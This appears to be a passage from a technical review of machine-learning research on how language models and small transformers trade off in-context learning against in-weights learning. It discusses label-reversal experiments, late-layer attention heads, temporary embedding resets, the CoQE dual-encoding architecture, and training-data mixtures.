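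The formula fitted Llama-3.1-8B well on yes-or-no questions about personality, with an average correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. Bigelow and colleagues also applied it to financial sentences whose three sentiment labels they had permuted. But a good fit does not rule out a gate, because in their Bayesian account the model averages the predictions of different possible tasks, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, so $p$ could be the gate's share. A model could weigh evidence gradually to set the gate, or add the evidence directly to the logits of the answers.

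The curves are therefore evidence against a model that always switches abruptly between two confident answers. Without the probabilities of labels other than those two, they don't show whether a gate opens gradually or logits are added.

### When small models fail to reverse labels

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight examples. The paper's main evidence that such models cannot reverse labels is a "semantic override rate" of zero. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible, so it would be zero even for a model that reversed every label.

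The separate scores are more useful. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers after eight examples with reversed labels, excluding answers that matched none of the task's labels. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Task | True label | Demonstrated label | Another label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 47.4% | 52.6% | – |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 58.9% | 27.0% | 14.1% |
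| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 53.9% | 23.8% | 22.3% |
| News topics (AG News) | 43.9% | 20.8% | 35.3% |

On film reviews, the model's answers were about halfway between the usual mapping and the reversed one. On SNLI, which has three labels, its errors were split almost evenly between the demonstrated label and the other wrong label. On AG News, the demonstrated label accounted for 37 per cent of errors, close to the 33 per cent expected from random choice among the three wrong topics. The reversed examples seem to have weakened the usual mapping without firmly establishing the new one.

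These third answers could come from adding logits or from a gate that sometimes relies on a poorly learned mapping, so they don't show how the model combines its sources. A test with arbitrary labels would have shown how well the model could learn the mapping from eight examples alone.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave GPT-J up to 40 examples with consistently permuted labels. On tasks with more than two labels, the model chose the permuted label more often as the number of examples grew, and about twice as often after 40 examples as with none. Some of its errors therefore came from following the examples, not just from confusion.

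Model size alone doesn't determine whether a model learns reversed labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models of about 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, including some without attention, learned them on some tasks. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) proposes that large models learn reversed labels because they are more easily swayed by noise, including wrong labels. According to its theory, this happens because large models use more features, while small models concentrate on the most important ones.

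Stored preferences can also persist on reasoning tasks. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models had to judge whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "Yes" and "No" reversed. Examples in the prompt worked poorly, and fine-tuning worked much better. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses images that contradict a model's expectations instead of reversed labels. Accuracy rose with more examples in Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 235 billion parameters, and the larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples.

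### Correct labels in the middle layers

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to find where in the models permuted labels take effect. This method applies the final unembedding to the residual stream after an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. GPT-J's accuracy in the early layers was similar with correct and permuted examples, but on nearly every dataset it diverged between layers 13 and 14. Accuracy then rose with correct examples and fell with permuted ones.

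Removing everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts with permuted labels from 37.4 to 47.7 per cent, averaged over 14 datasets. Removing only the attention heads in those layers had almost the same effect, whereas removing only the MLPs had little effect. In the larger GPT-NeoX, however, removing the later layers raised accuracy only from 45.2 to 46.1 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

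The researchers then searched GPT-J for late heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the query. They chose five using an artificial task about plants, sports and animals. On average, each head raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. Removing all five reduced the accuracy gap between examples with correct labels and examples with permuted labels by an average of 38.9 per cent across the other 14 datasets.

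This is good evidence that a small set of late heads carries part of the context's influence, but weaker evidence that these heads form a separate route. Removing them hardly affected accuracy with correctly labeled examples, but the model can answer in that case from the stored meanings alone. Testing it with arbitrary labels after removing the heads would show how much of its ability to use the context remained.

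*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a sharper change in newer models when all the examples have the same label. When every example was labelled "cat", Llama-3.2-1B favoured the correct answer "dog" over "cat" almost 100 per cent of the time in layers 9 to 11, but never by layer 14. However, all the test items described dogs, so a middle layer that always favoured the word "dog" would get the same score. Halawi and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing each label's probability with its median over the whole dataset.

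Liu also found that Qwen3-8B was right 42 per cent of the time when seven of eight examples had the wrong label, and never when all eight did. This looks like a switch, but the eighth wrong label also removed the only "dog" label from the examples. A model that uses stored meanings to choose among the labels in the context, as in CIWL, would also change its answer at exactly this point. When the labels were a mixture of nonsense words, models likewise put 42 to 67 per cent of their probability on those words and less than 0.2 per cent on the correct answer.

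### Conflict between the examples themselves

If models settle all disagreements in their late layers, a late change doesn't show that the context is overriding the weights. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) provide a useful control in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, which studies conflicts where the weights supplied no answer. In one task, a model had to infer from examples which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for, and in the other it had to learn invented words. Without examples, the models performed at chance.

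Changing a single example to fit a different rule reduced accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, even though correct examples always outnumbered it. In the arithmetic task, when the changed example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed that example's rule 81 per cent of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B.

Jiao and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect the rules in the models' internal states and found traces of both rules by the middle layers. The logit lens showed no noticeable probability for either rule until the late layers. One bad example reduced the final probability of the correct operation from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the wrong one from zero to 0.22. Performance improved, by up to about 10 per cent in the smallest model, when they removed a few late attention heads that the bad example had influenced.

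Late layers can therefore determine which of two answers from the context the model gives, and some late heads can promote the wrong one. Halawi and colleagues' late divergence could reflect the same process, except that one of the competing answers would come from the labels' usual meaning. However, the correct label was already above chance in GPT-J's middle layers, whereas neither answer had emerged by then in the arithmetic task. This difference would make sense if stored meanings affect the logits earlier than rules inferred from examples do.

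When Halawi and colleagues used the arbitrary labels "A" and "B", stopping early gave no better than chance accuracy on film reviews, which fits this explanation. But the stored answer could appear first and still pass through the late heads that process the examples.

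## Models built or trained to keep the two strategies apart

Giving in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL) separate components should let a network manage both if their conflict comes from sharing components. It should help little if the conflict comes from the training data or from both reducing the same error. Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model, for example, has no shared components and still shows the conflict.

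Most earlier remedies for fading in-context learning (ICL), such as wider networks, L2 regularisation and identical images in the context, were meant only to make ICL persist. Several groups have since tried to preserve both ICL and in-weights learning by changing the training procedure, the architecture or the data.

### Resetting what the network has memorised

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) studies ICL with tokens the network has stored nothing about. The test replaces a token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the network's input, with a random vector and checks whether the network can still do the task. The paper calls this ability structural ICL. A network can do well on the usual ICL tests but fail this one.

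Researchers first examined copies of BERT models, which process a whole sentence at once, saved during training. They trained a linear classifier to detect from a model's internal state whether a word was a noun or an adjective, then tested it on sentences such as "The dog is happy". In the conflict trials, they swapped the two words, as in "The happy is dog", so that each word's position indicated one part of speech and the model's stored knowledge of the word indicated the other. As training went on, the classifier's answers depended less on position and more on the word itself. When random vectors replaced both words, accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance.

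The main experiments used a six-layer network with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Given the sequence "is happy dog" and the query "dog", it had to produce "happy dog dog". For the query "happy", it had to produce "happy happy happy". The network therefore had to work out whether the query was a noun or an adjective, either from its place in the sequence or from its embedding. Both strategies then copy words from the context, so they compete only over the query's part of speech. One word in ten could be either a noun or an adjective, which made memorising a word's part of speech slightly unreliable. Without such words, the network never learned to use position.

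During ordinary training, accuracy with random vectors peaked early and then fell to zero, whether or not some words were much more common than others. When word frequencies differed greatly, the network also failed on the rarest words.

Anand and colleagues compared two ways of preserving structural in-context learning (ICL), the ability to handle unfamiliar tokens from context. In active forgetting, a method from earlier work, they replaced all the embeddings with new random vectors every 1,000 steps. The network then handled unfamiliar tokens almost perfectly but could no longer memorise anything in its embeddings. In temporary forgetting, their own method, the resets stop after a chosen number of steps and the embeddings then train normally. The network still used context for unfamiliar and rare words but relied on its weights for common ones. The longer the resets continued, the more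 it relied on context for common words too. L2 regularisation did not preserve structural ICL.

A repeat of the experiment used a version of Stephanie Chan and colleagues' task, with 1,600 tokens instead of handwritten characters. Resetting the embeddings every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000 steps was enough to preserve structural in-context learning while the network memorised the labels of common tokens.

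Temporary forgetting adds no components, so these networks have as many parameters as the ones they outperform. The comparison is still somewhat biased towards the new method, because the researchers searched for the best reset schedule for each word distribution but report only one setting for the alternative, a tenfold increase in weight decay.

The result fits the explanation based on learning speed. Each reset erases what the embeddings have memorised, so errors return and the rest of the network continues to learn from context. The result also shows that one ordinary transformer can have both abilities, so the conflict is not inevitable even when they share components.

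The embeddings suggest how the network selects a strategy. After ordinary training, nouns and adjectives formed separate clusters far from the random vectors, and structural ICL disappeared just as a classifier began to distinguish the clusters. After temporary forgetting, only the common words formed clusters, while the rare ones still resembled random vectors. The network could therefore follow the embedding when it indicates a part of speech and the position otherwise, without needing a separate gate. This rule depends on what the random vectors look like, and the networks failed on some random vectors drawn from distributions other than the one used for the resets.

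A variant of the method worked on an existing language model, GPT-2 large. In the test, the prompt states that all X are Y and all Y are Z, and the model has to complete "all X are" with Z rather than Y. GPT-2 large was right 93.3 per cent of the time with ordinary letters, but only 2 per cent of the time when X was an unfamiliar token. Anand and colleagues then fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia articles, replacing about 10 per cent of the tokens with random vectors and restoring the original embeddings after every step. Accuracy rose to 92.7 per cent with the unfamiliar token and fell slightly to 92.3 per cent with ordinary letters.

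Guessing would have been right half the time, so a score of 2 per cent indicates a systematic error. An induction head would make this error by copying Y, which followed "all X are" earlier in the prompt. So the original model may have been able to copy after an unfamiliar token but not to take the second step of the inference.

### Separate encoders for the context and the query

*Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* argues most directly for shared machinery. Guanyu Chen and colleagues trained transformers on the Omniglot task and compared the models' internal representations of the query in three contexts. The query's character appeared four times with the label 0 in the first context, four times with the label 1 in the second, and not at all in the third.

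A network with good in-weights learning and almost no in-context learning grouped its representations by character, and changing the label in the context hardly moved them. A network with some in-context learning and little in-weights learning showed the opposite pattern. A third network, trained on moderately skewed data, showed both patterns to some extent.

The researchers measured the grouping with the silhouette score,

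$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is a representation's average distance to others in its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 4, the score is 0.75. Networks that separated the two context labels more clearly did better on the ICL test, and networks that separated the characters more clearly did better on the IWL test.

This correlation is weak evidence about the cause of the conflict because the representations came from the last layer, just before the network produces its answer. A network that answers 0 in one context and 1 in the other must have different representations there, whatever mechanism produced them. The researchers found similar patterns in other layers, but they did not intervene on them.

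Their proposed remedy is to represent the task and the query as two separate vectors and combine them only at the end:

$$\hat{y} = \langle \omega, \varphi(x)\rangle.$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ depends only on the query, the task vector $\omega$ depends on the context, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results. If $\varphi(x)$ is $(2, 1)$, changing the task vector from $(3, -1)$ to $(-1, 4)$ changes the result from 5 to 2 without changing $\varphi(x)$. Mathematicians call the set of all such linear functions on a space its dual space, which is where the paper's title comes from.

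Chen and colleagues prove that standard attention cannot always be written in this form. With a single pair in the context, a head's output can take the form

$$\frac{1}{1+t\,e^{-ax}},$$

where the context determines $t$. No curve in this family is a weighted sum of others with different values of $t$, so no finite list of features of $x$ can produce them all. They conclude that standard attention entangles the context with the query, and suggest that this causes the conflict.

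But entanglement in this sense does not rule out separate routes. The small network in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* uses standard attention, and ablation still separates its induction head from its memorised map. Removing the softmax from attention does not solve the problem. A simple form of linear attention can keep the two vectors apart in theory, but a 12-layer linear transformer averaged 50.5 per cent on Chen and colleagues' ICL test, where guessing would give 50.

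### How CoQE combines its two sources

The new architecture, CoQE (for "context-query encoding"), has two modules. An image network encodes each character on its own, and a transformer processes the encoded context. CoQE also stores a vector for each label. When a label appears in the context, the transformer computes a new vector that replaces the stored one. CoQE then compares the query with the vectors of all the labels, some new and some stored, and outputs the label that matches best.

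The choice between context and weights is built into the model and applies to each label separately. If the context contains labels 24 and 25, the model takes their vectors from the context and the vectors of all other labels from the weights.

The table gives accuracy averaged over five kinds of training data, which differ in the share of bursty sequences and in how much more common some characters are than others.

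| Model | Parameters | ICL | IWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 12 layers, small image network | 0.9 million | 64.4% | 47.3% |
| Transformer, 4 layers, medium image network | 1.0 million | 50.3% | 71.3% |
| CoQE, 4 layers, medium image network | 1.0 million | 88.7% | 79.2% |
| Transformer, 4 layers, large image network | 2.0 million | 50.3% | 88.5% |
| CoQE, 4 layers, large image network | 2.0 million | 90.7% | 86.7% |

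CoQE's advantage at in-context learning doesn't come from having more parameters. Its in-weights learning is less consistent. When a few characters dominated the training data, the smaller CoQE scored 63.1 per cent on the in-weights learning test, compared with 98.6 per cent for the transformer of the same size.

All the models trained for 100,000 steps of 24 sequences, or 2.4 million sequences in total. Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained for five times as many steps, so some of the transformers in this comparison may not have had time to learn to copy. The short training also doesn't show whether CoQE's ICL would survive the much longer training in which Singh, Chan and colleagues saw ICL fade.

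Enlarging the image network in front of a 12-layer transformer, a change that does not separate the two strategies, raised average IWL from 47.3 to 82.4 per cent and reduced ICL to chance. The transformer itself and the size of its input vectors stayed the same, so the change should have mattered less if the strategies competed mainly for space in the residual stream. A larger image network makes characters easier to recognise and probably easier to memorise, so the result fits a race between the strategies better.

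### Separate encoders were not enough

CoQE differs from the transformers in its training as well as its architecture. A second loss trains the stored vectors to give the right answer without the context, so memorising continues to improve even when the context already provides the answer. The researchers also add random noise to the network's logits and increase it as training proceeds.

CoQE needed the noise to do well on both tests. Without it, CoQE scored 99.6 per cent on the IWL test but only 55.1 per cent on the ICL test, and ICL appeared early and then faded, much as in an ordinary transformer. With the default noise, it scored 89.3 per cent on the IWL test and 91.2 per cent on the ICL test.

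Separate pathways alone did not prevent the conflict, because a separate module for the context can still memorise associations if they reduce the error. Chen and colleagues noticed that without noise, the vectors computed from the context tended to become as fixed as the stored ones. The transformer module receives the labels in the context as well as the images, so it could learn to ignore the image next to a label such as 24 and produce a description of the character that usually has that label. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues suspect that the first layer of their network did the same when it switched from copying to context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL).

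With noise, an ordinary transformer's average scores fell slightly, to 62.0 per cent on ICL and 42.3 per cent on IWL. So the architecture does contribute, but only in combination with changes to the training. To measure how much the second loss contributes, an experimenter could train an ordinary transformer with an added loss that rewards correct answers given without the context.

The researchers also tested L2 regularisation and a version of temporary forgetting on Omniglot. Neither gave the transformer both abilities, and with temporary forgetting its ICL stayed at chance. This does not contradict Anand and colleagues' results, because their method prepares a network for random embeddings. Unfamiliar Omniglot characters are real drawings, which the image network does not turn into random vectors.

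In one experiment, GPT-2 learned to answer short arithmetic problems that followed a list of sums, such as "42 + 4 = 46". A modified version kept the encodings of the question and the sums separate, without noise or a second loss, by blocking attention from the question to the sums and combining the two encodings only at the output. It did much better than ordinary GPT-2 when the sums used letters, as in "L + Y = E", and the problem could be solved only from the context. This supports the idea that separation itself helps. However, the test of IWL measured accuracy on ordinary sums whose answers were in the prompt, so a model could pass it by copying.

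### Growing a network or reusing its layers

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* examines looped and grown networks, whose layers have more in common than usual. A looped network passes its input through the same block of layers several times. A grown network starts with few layers. The researchers duplicate some of them during training, and each copy then trains independently. Neither design assigns separate parts to ICL and IWL.

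Kapl and colleagues trained four networks on bursty Omniglot sequences with fixed labels: two ordinary ones, with 4 and 12 layers, a looped one that applied 4 layers three times, and a grown one that went from 4 layers to 8 and then 12. As in-context learning faded, the looped and grown networks kept more of it than the ordinary 12-layer network, but their in-weights learning was weaker.

The grown network matched the four-layer network on both tests, so it seems to have kept the balance of abilities it had when it was shallow. The added layers did not improve its IWL. The looped network had about the same ICL as the grown one but considerably lower IWL, so growing preserved the two abilities better than looping did. Neither network matched the IWL of the ordinary 12-layer network.

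The networks had the same width, batch size and optimiser, but not all had the same number of parameters. The looped network had four distinct layers, while the ordinary deep network had 12. Having fewer weights for memorising could explain why the looped network had lower IWL than the deep network, but not why it had lower IWL than the four-layer network.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite effect of depth. Their 12-layer transformer with the small image network showed some ICL, while the four-layer one showed none. They trained for less time and included sequences that were not bursty. Depth alone evidently does not reliably predict which strategy a network will use.

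When labels changed in every sequence, so that only copying worked, the looped, grown and four-layer networks learned to copy sooner than the 12-layer one, but all four networks were almost perfect by a million steps.

Kapl and colleagues traced how growing a network spreads copying through it, using language models with about 3 billion parameters. Of the 12 heads with the highest induction scores in the grown model, ten descended through duplication from two heads that already behaved like induction heads in the original four layers. When the researchers removed many of the top induction heads, performance on tasks defined by examples fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, even if they spared the leading task-vector heads. However, they trained only one model of each kind at this size, and the ablations did not test recall of stored facts.

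### Mixing related and unrelated examples

Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, changed the examples but not the architecture. They fine-tuned four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate, write database queries and convert sentences into formal commands, with up to five solved examples in each translation prompt. They wanted the models to learn the task in their weights but still benefit from a closely related example in the prompt.

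Each of the usual ways of choosing training examples taught models either to use similar examples or to do without them, but not both. Models trained with random examples gained almost nothing when the prompt included a closely related one, and in that case they did worse than models fine-tuned with no examples. Models trained only with the most similar examples used them well, but in most of the translation tests they did worse when the prompt contained nothing similar.

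The researchers mix three kinds of context in training. A fraction $1-p$ of the prompts contain random examples, $p/2$ contain the examples most similar to the new input, and $p/2$ contain one similar example along with random ones. In some prompts of the first two kinds, they replace an example with a paraphrase of the new input, paired with the correct answer. The third kind matters because the model has to find the useful example among irrelevant ones. Models trained on this mixture were among the best at all levels of similarity.

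Malu and colleagues tracked three scores during training. With random examples, the in-context learning score fell steadily. With similar examples, the in-weights learning score stayed lower and the model copied more from the prompt. With a mixture of the two, the model kept both abilities and copying declined.

The scores are harder to interpret than their names suggest. The IWL score compares a model's answer after random examples with its answer after none, so a model that always gave the same wrong translation would get the maximum score. The copying test shuffles the answers in the prompt and counts an output as copying if it resembles any answer other than the one next to the paraphrase. Because the correct translation is among those answers, a model that translated correctly from its weights would appear to be copying. So would a model that used its knowledge of the language to pick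 out the right answer, which would be a form of CIWL.

The accuracy results, which don't depend on these scores, show that the choice of training examples can preserve both abilities in an unmodified transformer, as Stephanie Chan and colleagues found with skewed data. But Malu and colleagues did not match the amount of computation across methods, and they relied on another language model to write the paraphrases in their mixture. Without the paraphrases, accuracy fell when the prompt contained a very similar example.

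### Using a separated network as a control

CoQE's success suggests that sharing an encoding can contribute to the conflict, but not that an ordinary transformer contains two routes. Separate modules would help if a transformer had two routes that interfered with each other. They would help just as much if it had a single computation that could favour either the context or the weights, because the designer would have supplied the second route by replacing that computation with two modules.

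CoQE is more useful for calibrating ablation experiments, since its structure is known in advance. Removing the vectors computed from the context should destroy ICL and spare IWL, while scrambling the stored vectors should do the reverse. Damaging the image network should impair both, because both depend on recognising the character. An experimenter could make the comparison that Davies's argument requires by applying small random lesions throughout both CoQE and an ordinary transformer trained on the same data.
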